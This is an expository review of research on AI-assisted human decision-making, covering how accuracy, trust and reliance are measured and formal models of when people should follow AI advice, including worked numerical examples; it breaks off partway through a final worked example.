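# How the Level of AI Assistance Affects Human Decision Accuracy and Trust

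## Levels of AI help and how accuracy and trust are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system supplies evidence, a prediction or a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to vet loan applicants, while members of the public ask chatbots whether a symptom needs a doctor. Researchers study how often the resulting decisions are right, and how this changes with the quality of the system, how much of the work it does and how much people trust it. People sometimes catch the system's mistakes, which is the usual argument for keeping them in charge, but they also sometimes accept its mistakes or reject its good advice. Researchers disagree partly because they compare assisted people with different baselines.

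### Three accuracies

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions each. For each image, the dermatologist first set a slider between benign and malignant, then saw the AI's setting beside it and could move the slider again. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong on 5 of the 24 images and told participants at the start that the AI was about 80% accurate.

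The counts cover 5,352 decisions. The unaided baseline is the accuracy of comparable people on the same task without AI help. Here it is the accuracy of the dermatologists' first answers, which was 63.9%. Assisted accuracy, the accuracy of people's final decisions when they have AI help, was 64.9%. The AI alone was right 79.2% of the time. AI help therefore raised the dermatologists' accuracy by one percentage point, though they would have gained about 15 points by always copying the AI.

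Impairment means assisted accuracy below the unaided baseline, and these dermatologists did not show it. They also did not achieve complementarity, which means assisted accuracy above both the unaided baseline and the AI alone. Help can be worthwhile without complementarity. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data in which people answering multiple-choice questions gained 21 points from a chatbot, although the stronger of the two chatbots, GPT-4o, would have done better without them. A hospital that must leave the diagnosis to a doctor should care mostly about the unaided baseline, while one considering automation needs to know the accuracy of the AI alone.

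A single accuracy figure can also hide the fact that AI help improved decisions on some cases but not others. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* had three radiologists look for a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. Among children who had it, the radiologists caught 49.7% of cases alone and 47.6% with the AI (a difference well within chance), while the AI alone caught 81.7%. Among children who did not have it, the radiologists correctly cleared 77.1% alone and 93% with the AI, which beat the AI's own 81.7%. They therefore achieved complementarity only on the children without the condition. The exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight, because there were only three radiologists and one of them improved by 37.6 points on those children.

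### Three meanings of "more AI"

Researchers studying the effects of "more AI" may mean a more accurate AI, an AI that handles more of the decision, or a person who gives the AI's advice more weight.

Researchers vary how often the AI is right by swapping models or controlling its errors. They vary the level of assistance, meaning how much of the decision the AI does, by changing what it shows. Lai and Tan did this in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Some participants got nothing from the AI, some saw examples or highlighted words, some saw its verdict, and some saw the verdict along with the AI's accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed the experiment. Engineers have finer scales for the level of assistance, called stages of automation. The weight given to the AI's evidence is a property of the person.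 In Kong and colleagues' model, it is a number that multiplies the AI's evidence before the person adds it to her own, so a weight of zero means she ignores the AI.

*Beyond Recommender (2024)* varied the AI's role and its performance separately. When the AI recommended an answer, people rejected less good advice but accepted more bad advice. The reverse happened when it played devil's advocate. An "analyser" role, which supported the decision without recommending an answer, reduced both errors, but only when the AI performed poorly.

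Accuracy follows a different curve for each meaning. The curve for weight is the easiest to picture. A person who gives the AI no weight is as accurate as she is unaided, and one who gives it overwhelming weight is as accurate as the AI. In between, she can be more accurate than either. In the model of Kong and colleagues, if a person and an AI are each right 76% of the time and share no evidence, weighting them equally raises accuracy to 84%, while relying entirely on either one leaves it at 76%. Kong and colleagues also show that a more accurate AI can lead to less accurate decisions if the person double-counts evidence she shares with it. The curve for level of assistance is the hardest to interpret because the levels have an order but no measured distance between them.

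An effect is non-linear if its size changes from one step to the next, and non-monotonic if it also changes direction. An experiment with two levels, such as no AI and AI, can show neither, since a straight line passes through any two points. Detecting either takes at least three levels, and even three will miss a turn that falls between two of them. If each level has its own group, comparing one step with the next takes three groups instead of two, and each group needs about three times as many people as it would for measuring a single step with the same precision. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so some flattening near the top is weak evidence about how people use advice.

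### Right advice and wrong advice

The one-point gain among the dermatologists is an average over two kinds of case. Küper and colleagues sorted every decision by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 2,847 |
| right | right | wrong | 6 |
| wrong | right | right | 139 |
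| wrong | right | wrong | 1,245 |
| right | wrong | right | 487 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 543 |

With the AI's advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.5% when the AI was right and fell from 51.0% to 43.9% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because right advice was almost four times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had erred more often and the dermatologists had behaved the same way, the overall gain would have shrunk and eventually become a loss. Formal models of advice-taking can be used to find that break-even point. Assisted accuracy measured with one AI is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the same people would be with another.

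*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) divides yes-or-no decisions into those where the person follows the AI and those where she overrides it. Assisted accuracy is the share of all decisions in which she correctly follows or correctly overrides the AI. The AI's own accuracy is the share in which she correctly follows or wrongly overrides it, because the AI was right whenever the override was wrong. Both measures include the cases where she correctly follows the AI, so people with AI help are more accurate than the AI alone exactly when their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones.

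How often people follow the AI is therefore a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making (2022)* gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. She scores 100% if she overrides only wrong advice and 33.3% if she overrides only right advice. Overriding at random would give her about 56%, which is worse than always following the AI.

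### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is a person's expectation that the AI's advice is good, an attitude researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following that advice. The two can easily differ, since a doctor may follow a system she doubts because she is short of time, or ignore one she thinks excellent because she is confident in her own judgment. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. The link may look weak partly because the questionnaires are too general. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about one specific piece of health advice, and the answers were more closely related to behaviour than scores on existing general scales were.

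Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in the AI matches how often the AI is right. *CRiDiT (2026)*, a test system for AI tools, computes it by subtracting an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A large positive difference counts as over-trust and a large negative one as under-trust. Because the calculation needs both estimates, a questionnaire alone cannot measure calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI (2026)* criticizes much of the research for still reporting only an overall trust rating.

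Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. These sound like definitions anyone could apply, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found several competing ways of counting in a review of 22 experiments. The older way takes every case of wrong advice and asks whether the final answer was wrong too. By that count the dermatologists over-relied in 56% of the cases where the AI erred. Most of those answers, however, were wrong before the AI appeared. The newer way keeps only the cases in which one party was right and the other wrong, and uses two measures:

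- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice. The dermatologists managed 10%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept in the face of wrong advice. Here they managed 85.6%, which puts over-reliance at 14%.

Under-reliance, by contrast, is higher on the newer count (90%) than on the older one (30%). Comparing rates across studies therefore requires checking which denominator each study uses.

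Other measures don't depend on who was right. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Weight of advice suits answers on a scale. It is the distance between the person's first and final answers, divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A person who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.25.

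Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice case by case. Whether the dermatologists showed it depends on the measure. By weight of advice, they moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. But they gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice, which suggests the opposite. The scoring probably contributes to this. Küper and colleagues marked any setting between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a doctor who moved from a right answer into that range was marked wrong, while one who started on the wrong side had to move past the range to be marked right.

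Guo and colleagues distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases (poor discrimination). They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and then calculate three scores. The first is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks the better-supported answer. The second is the score of the same decision-maker when forced to follow the AI as often as the participants did, but free to choose when. The third is the participants' actual score. The drop from the first score to the second is the loss from the wrong amount of reliance, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from poor discrimination.

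Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI too often, but Guo and colleagues found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from participants' poor ability to distinguish when to follow the AI from when not to, so telling them to trust it less would barely have helped. The ideal score in this analysis is generous, since it treats the outcome of every case as knowable, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

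### Study designs and baselines

Experimenters either assign separate groups to work with and without the AI, or have everyone answer first, see the advice and then revise. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the answer-first design and 4 showed the advice from the start, with some doing both. The answer-first design is useful because, without an initial answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

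Answering before seeing the AI's advice also changes the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first answer, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure (2023)* adds that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have done the work themselves. Either effect would lower reliance, so the dermatologists might have relied on the AI more if they had seen its setting immediately.

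Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a large benefit from answering before consulting AI. They gave 130 people two classic brain-teasers. Those without AI scored 33.0%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 48.8%, and those who had the chance to answer first scored 66.7%. The last group also sent about twice as many prompts per person, so part of the difference comes from getting more help. They scored 33.7 points higher than the group without AI and 28.2 points higher than on their own first answers, which averaged 38.5%. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment could not have revealed over-reliance. Fogliato and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI from the start on predictions of re-arrest, using an AI that made mistakes, and saw no clear difference in accuracy.

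A baseline that is too low hides impairment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* gave one group GPT-5 for eleven fraction problems and then took it away for three more, on which the group did worse than people who had worked alone throughout. Unaided trials that follow assisted ones may therefore measure people whose performance the AI has already reduced. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* used this order, and accuracy at checking health claims fell from 88.6% on the first four trials, which were assisted, to 69.2% on the last four, which were not. It is unknown how much of the drop comes from losing the AI's help and how much from tiredness or the after-effect of having had that help. Answer-first studies carry a subtler risk, because people see the case again when they revise their answer, and this may help even without AI.

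If unaided readers are more experienced than aided readers or have easier scans, the baseline is too high, and AI help can appear to impair accuracy when it does not. Random assignment guards against this, but figures pooled from separate studies lack this protection. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that unaided readers found 83% of fractures, aided readers 88% and AI alone 89%. These figures come from seven, three and twenty-nine sets of results respectively, so any one group of readers may not have improved by the five points that separate aided from unaided readers.

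Most experiments also study people the first time they use the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30. Participants in such a study have little chance to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

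### An objection to trust calibration

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think the field's aim of calibrating trust is too narrow. They imagine a hiker at a fork with a storm approaching, whose AI correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips and is hurt. The advice was right and the trust was warranted, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Calibration, they argue, assumes known options, settled goals and a correct answer against which to judge the AI. They call problems with these features small-world, and say that many real decisions lack them.

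One reply to Benk and Sokol is that calibration is necessary even if it is not enough. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits (2025)* calls it a necessary condition for the most appropriate decision "with respect to a given goal", and with that qualification it accepts much of their argument. Another reply is to formalise the problem better, as Guo and colleagues do. Benk and Sokol answer that formalisation works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about.

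The objection mostly limits accuracy research to decisions that have a correct answer, and those who raise it accept that calibration is useful for these decisions. Judging whether a lesion is malignant is one example. There may be no correct answer to whether a frail patient should have the lesion removed, so an accuracy score for that decision would mean little.

Even inside the boundary, calibration is not always the best target. Kong and colleagues use "trust" to mean the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, and in their model the weight that produces the most accurate decisions is sometimes below full value. If a person counts evidence she shares with the AI twice, giving the AI too little weight can offset the error. Persuading her to give it full weight without also correcting the double-counting can make her decisions worse.

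## Models of when to follow advice

How often an AI has to be right for its help to be worthwhile depends on how people respond to good and bad advice. A few short models make this relationship precise.

### The break-even point

Let k be the share of cases on which the AI is right, G the accuracy a person gains on those cases, and L the accuracy she loses on the rest. Her assisted accuracy is her unaided baseline plus kG minus (1 − k)L. It exceeds the baseline only when kG is larger than (1 − k)L, which rearranges to:

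k > L / (G + L)

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time unaided, 85% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Then G, the gain from right advice, is 15 points and L, the loss from wrong advice, is 30 points, so the AI must be right more than two thirds of the time to improve her accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time raises her accuracy to 76%, while one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 67%. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment gained about 3 points from right advice and lost about 7 from wrong advice. Their AI had to be right about 69% of the time for them to break even, and its actual accuracy was ten points higher.

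In medicine, the same formula is known as the treatment threshold. In Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, described in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that point as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which equals L/(G + L) when G is the benefit and L is the harm. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives the same threshold for an AI agent deciding whether to consult outside evidence, and shows that it rises with the agent's own ability. It also rises with a person's ability. If the person in the example improved to 75% unaided, but right advice still raised her only to 85% and wrong advice still lowered her accuracy by 30 points, she would need an AI that was right 75% of the time.

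G and L depend partly on the person's skill and partly on how she handles disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so right advice can help only where the person was wrong, and wrong advice can hurt only where she was right. In the example, she accepts right advice in half the cases where she was wrong (15 points out of a possible 30) and wrong advice in 43% of the cases where she was right (30 points out of a possible 70). If those two rates were equal, she would not be distinguishing right advice from wrong, and break-even would be exactly her own accuracy of 70%. She would then need an AI more accurate than herself. If she can tell right advice from wrong, she may benefit even from an AI that is somewhat less accurate than she is.

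As long as G and L stay fixed, assisted accuracy changes linearly with AI accuracy. In the example, every ten points of AI accuracy add 4.5 points to assisted accuracy. Any bend must therefore come from a change in G or L, and the obvious cause is people changing their behaviour as the AI gets better or worse. Suppose a person accepts opposing advice at random, at a rate equal to the AI's accuracy. If the AI is never right, she ignores it and scores 70%. At 35% AI accuracy, she accepts enough bad advice to fall to 58%. At 70% AI accuracy, she scores 70% again, and at 90% she reaches 88%. The effect is non-monotonic even though her skill has not changed. The other source of bends is a change in the AI's mistakes. If a better AI's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, L rises even though people are as careful as before.

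### Accepting advice without discrimination

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013; first presented in 1989) argues that a person who weighs a computer's advice can do worse than both someone who always follows it and someone who never looks at it. In its example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user is right 60% of the time unaided. She considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. When she rejects one, she has to solve the problem in the time left, and is then right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 55%, the average of 70% and 40%.

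Lehner and colleagues assume that she is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. Her accuracy then rises linearly with the share of advice she accepts, in this example from 40% if she rejects everything to 70% if she accepts everything. She has to accept more than two thirds of the advice to match her accuracy without the aid.

The impairment in this example comes entirely from the lost time. If she were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, the line would run from 60% to 70% and never fall below her baseline. But the line would still be straight, so she should still either always follow the aid or always ignore it, depending on which of them is more accurate. If the aid is less accurate than she is, the line slopes downwards, and accepting more of its advice indiscriminately lowers her accuracy.

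A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still notice some of its mistakes, as when an image classifier mislabels a picture that most people recognise at once. It is therefore too strong to assume no discrimination, meaning that the person cannot tell good advice from bad. Lehner and colleagues thought the assumption was fair because the alternative seemed to require the less accurate problem-solver to judge the more accurate one before working on the problem herself.

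They also calculated how much a user would gain from being able to tell right advice from wrong. A user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice scores 66%, which is higher than her score without the aid but lower than the aid's own. They then considered a user who knows nothing about the aid's weaknesses but correctly predicts her own success 70% of the time, and uses the aid only when she expects to fail. She scores 74%, higher than she or the aid would score alone. This doesn't show that self-knowledge is the better skill, because the second calculation leaves out the time penalty for deciding. Without that penalty, the first user also scores 74%.

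### The inverse-U curve

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, builds a model on this kind of self-knowledge. A worker answers first and knows her chance of being right. She then sees a recommendation from an AI that is right with chance k, and follows it whenever her own chance is below a cutoff t.

If the decision maker raises her cutoff t slightly, she hands the AI a few more cases, each of which she had about a t chance of getting right herself. The AI gets each one right with chance k, so her expected accuracy on those cases changes by k − t. This change is positive when t is below k, zero at t = k and negative above it. Accuracy plotted against reliance is therefore an inverse U with its peak at t = k. The distribution of her chances affects the height of the peak and how much reliance it takes to get there, but the best cutoff is always k.

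For a worked example, take a task with many answer options, so that her chance can be close to zero (with two options even a coin flip is right half the time), and let her chances be spread evenly from 0 to 1. She follows the AI in a share t of cases, which contributes kt to her accuracy. The cases she keeps contribute (1 − t²)/2. Her accuracy is:

kt + (1 − t²)/2

If she ignores the AI, her expected accuracy is 0.50. With k = 0.6, it rises to 0.68 at the best cutoff and falls to 0.60 if she always follows the AI. With k = 0.3, the AI is much less accurate than she is, but using it only where her own chance of being right is below 0.3 still raises her expected accuracy to 0.545. Raising the cutoff further shrinks that gain, and once t exceeds 0.6 she does worse than if she ignored the AI. If she always follows it, her expected accuracy is 0.30.

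These figures average over all cases, including those where she and the AI agree. Disagreement changes the odds, because two different answers cannot both be right. If her chance of being right was 80% and the AI's was 60%, and their errors are independent and rarely produce the same wrong answer, then disagreement lowers her chance to about 62% and the AI's to about 23%. Whichever was more likely to be right still is, so the best cutoff is still k.

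Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories with help from an AI that was 85% accurate. Some knew that the person evaluating them for further work would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases and had a final accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for workers whose switching stayed private. They therefore lost about 0.6 correct answers for each switch they gave up. Near the peak of the inverse U, they should have lost almost none, which suggests that they were already relying on the AI far too little. The experiment fits the rising side of the curve but doesn't test the falling side.

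### What breaks if people misjudge their chances

The inverse-U model assumes that the AI is equally reliable in every case. If the cases that are hard for the person are also hard for the AI, she hands over the cases where it does worst, and the benefit shrinks. Shared evidence also leads to double-counting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lets the AI's reliability vary and has it display its confidence. The person then does best to follow the AI when its confidence is high enough that it is more accurate than she is. A less accurate AI can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The inverse-U model also leaves out the effort of thinking. When that effort is counted, as in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational person may follow an AI she knows is less accurate than she is.

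The cutoff rule's most important assumption is that a person knows her own chances of being right. People do behave somewhat as the rule says, though without a sharp cutoff. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), more confidence in a first answer went with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58), whether or not either answer was right. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), highly confident people accepted 29.8% of recommendations from an AI described as 80% accurate and 16.0% from one with a lower stated accuracy. Less confident people accepted 39.8% from the AI with the lower stated accuracy, and the higher stated accuracy made no significant difference to them.

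Misjudgment can take two forms, which reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Suppose first that she overrates her own chance of being right by 20 points in every case. If the AI is right 60% of the time (k = 0.6), she stops following it when her true chance reaches 0.4 instead of 0.6, and her accuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.66. The loss is small because accuracy changes little near the best threshold. Misjudging the AI works the same way. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, and therefore delegates too much. In the evenly spread example, that mistake would lower accuracy by about an eighth of a percentage point.

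Now suppose instead that her confidence is unrelated to which of her answers are right. The cases she hands over are then no harder than the ones she keeps, and the curve collapses into the straight line of Lehner and colleagues:

| Share of cases where she follows the AI | k = 0.6, knows her chances | k = 0.6, confidence unrelated | k = 0.3, knows her chances | k = 0.3, confidence unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
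| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.635 | 0.53 | 0.545 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Any reliance on the weaker AI now makes her decisions worse. She can no longer outperform the stronger AI, and her best policy is to always follow its advice.

Studies of real people support the idea that self-knowledge helps. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) found that, in an image-judging experiment, people with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more from AI than equally able people with less accurate beliefs. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, whose accuracy was on average only 0.52 points higher with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence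 was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.49 points more. These are correlations, and the measure captures only overall over- or underconfidence, which does little harm in the model. It doesn't capture whether a radiologist is more confident about the X-rays she reads correctly.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) helped some participants match their confidence to their accuracy. These participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, while those of participants without this help were not. However, the helped participants were already 78% accurate before they saw any advice, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from using the AI better.

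Advice can also distort the estimate that the cutoff rule depends on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI was wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. The drop in accuracy is expected because the AI was always wrong, but the rise in confidence is more worrying. If a person judges her confidence only after seeing the advice, that confidence may already reflect the advice.

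### Amount and quality of reliance

Like Guo and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality, meaning how well a person chooses which recommendations to follow. But Schoeffer and colleagues measure the amount by counting every recommendation the person follows, including those that match what she would have answered anyway. People who rely on the AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy, but the amount of reliance still limits how accurate they can be. On yes-or-no decisions, a person can beat an AI that is right 70% of the time only if she follows it in more than 40% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time only if she follows it in more than 80%.

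The distinction matters when researchers compare ways of presenting advice. Suppose people follow a random half of the recommendations from the AI that is right 70% of the time, so their decisions are right half the time. With one type of explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but the first group has become excellent at spotting good advice and the second has become as bad at it as possible.

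Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of a person's reliance from 0 to 1, based on where her accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for the amount of advice she follows. The score is awkward to compare across studies because, in this example, people who choose at random which advice to follow score 0.5 if they follow half of it but only 0.3 if they follow 70%. The score also depends on the person's own skill. Someone who never looks at the AI's advice and is right 60% of the time will agree with it in about 54% of cases by coincidence, and she will be more accurate than if she had followed that share of the advice at random.

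*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that complementarity places two requirements on people who never abandon an answer that the AI shares. In the cases where a person keeps her answer against the AI's, the AI must be wrong more often than right. In the cases where she switches to the AI's answer, her original answer must have been wrong more often than right. The second requirement is the break-even condition again, since it means that switching gains more right answers than it loses.

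Campagner and colleagues checked seven sets of clinical data and found complementarity in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who failed the first requirement. Clinicians in those four datasets who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, while those who were wrong at first rejected right advice 59% to 84% of the time. They deferred little to the AI, and most of their lost accuracy came from overriding it too often. This seems to contradict Campagner and colleagues' explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

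Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance in ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but also 53% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, the procedure beat ordinary advice by about 4.5 points.

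Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary advice to both poor discrimination between right and wrong advice and too little reliance on the AI. Based on their averages, too little reliance seems to matter more. The usual index of discrimination in signal detection theory, which is zero for someone who cannot tell right from wrong advice, is about 0.43 for the people taking advice and 0.48 for the second person. The two discriminate almost equally well and differ mainly in how often they side with the AI.

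However, averages over the ten tasks hide large differences between them. On the fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers would barely have beaten the AI there. When people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They already had no overall bias towards or away from the AI's advice, so following it more or less often would not have helped them much unless they got better at telling when it was right.

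## Models in which the person and the AI share evidence

A doctor and an AI that read the same scan can make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If the two rely on separate evidence, a second flag raises it to 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who puts the probability at 83% in that case is showing correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

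Amin and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published this framework in February 2026. It models a person who estimates a quantity. The same six researchers also developed the model of Kong and colleagues, which covers yes-or-no decisions and adds a weight for trust.

### Cues and overlap

Both papers treat evidence as a pool of cues, small independent pieces of information that a person or an AI may have. Kong and colleagues score each cue by its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how likely the cue is if the answer is yes divided by how likely it is if the answer is no. Taking the logarithm lets the scores of independent cues be added. A feature three times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones scores about +1.1 for malignancy, and one three times as common in benign lesions scores about −1.1. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a total above zero favours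 yes and one below zero favours no.

Capability is the average total score in favour of the right answer, and it grows with the number of cues. Working alone, someone with a capability of 1 is right 76% of the time, and someone with a capability of 2 is right 84% of the time.

Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI uses ten equally informative cues and the person has eight of them, the overlap is 0.8. The overlap cannot be high when the AI is much more capable than the person, because the person has too few cues. If the AI is four times as capable, the overlap is at most 0.25.

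Both papers argue that the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's depends more on the subject matter than on how good the AI is. If a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays about the same. Giving the AI a new kind of data, such as records the person never sees, could lower that share.

### The decision rule

Let H be the person's capability, A the AI's capability, and λ the overlap. The person sees her own total and the AI's, but not the cues behind the AI's total. She multiplies her total by u and the AI's by v, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is above zero.

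Two traits determine these weights. Correlation awareness, α, is the fraction of the true overlap that she allows for, from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness). The trust weight, β, then scales the AI's evidence up or down, with 1 meaning full value:

u = (H − αλA) / (H − α²λ²A)

v = β × H(1 − αλ) / (H − α²λ²A)

With complete neglect, u is 1 and v is β, so the person adds the AI's evidence as if all of it were new. With full awareness and full trust, the weights are the best possible for someone who sees only the two totals.

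Her accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (uH + vA) / √(2(u²H + v²A + 2uvλA))

The numerator is how far the weighted evidence favours the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much that evidence varies from case to case. The denominator's first term comes from chance variation in the person's own cues, and its second from chance variation in the AI's. The third comes from the shared cues, which push both totals in the same direction and so make their sum vary more. Φ converts the ratio r into a probability, which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below r.

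Double-counting can cause errors. Suppose the shared cues add up to −2, her private cues add up to +3, and the AI has no other cues. Her own total is +1, which counts all the evidence once, so she would answer yes. When she adds the AI's total of −2, she gets −1 and switches to no. The shared cues were misleading, and counting them twice made them outweigh her private cues. If she had multiplied the AI's total by a trust weight of 0.3, her total would have been +0.4 and she would have kept her answer.

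When the AI agrees with her, double-counting can't change her answer. It only makes her too confident.

### Why correct weighting never hurts

Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of AI help equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The information's value is never negative because a person can always ignore it. Someone who weighs it correctly incurs no penalty. Their proof covers scores such as squared error, but the reasoning also applies to yes-or-no accuracy, since the best weighting must be at least as accurate as ignoring the AI or copying it.

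In this framework, AI advice makes a person's decisions worse only because of how she uses it. A weak or redundant AI does no harm if she knows that it is weak or redundant.

### The three regions

Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of AI capability and overlap into three regions: impairment, complementarity and automation. In the automation region, the AI alone is the most accurate. People still benefit from AI help in this region, but they would benefit more from copying the AI.

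If she neglects the overlap completely, impairment occurs when

A < H(β + 2λ − 2) / β

The right-hand side is positive only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, so with full trust the overlap must be above one half. Automation occurs when

A > H(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Complementarity occurs between the two thresholds. More overlap raises the lower threshold and lowers the upper one, until the range between them disappears at complete overlap. More trust raises both thresholds, so the AI must be better before its help is worth having, but the person can also still contribute when working with a better AI.

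The February model has the same three regions, but complementarity disappears before the overlap is complete. In this model, the person also starts with an expectation about the quantity, and double-counting makes her give it too little weight. Kong and colleagues find a similar effect for yes-or-no decisions when one answer is more common than the other.

Both papers conclude that automation eventually becomes the most accurate option as AI improves. This conclusion assumes that the overlap stays above zero and that people never get better at using the AI's evidence. The second assumption matters because a person who weighed that evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

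### A worked example

Take a person with a capability of 1, an overlap of 0.8, complete neglect and full trust. Both weights are then 1, and the formula reduces to:

r = (1 + A) / √(2(1 + 2.6A))

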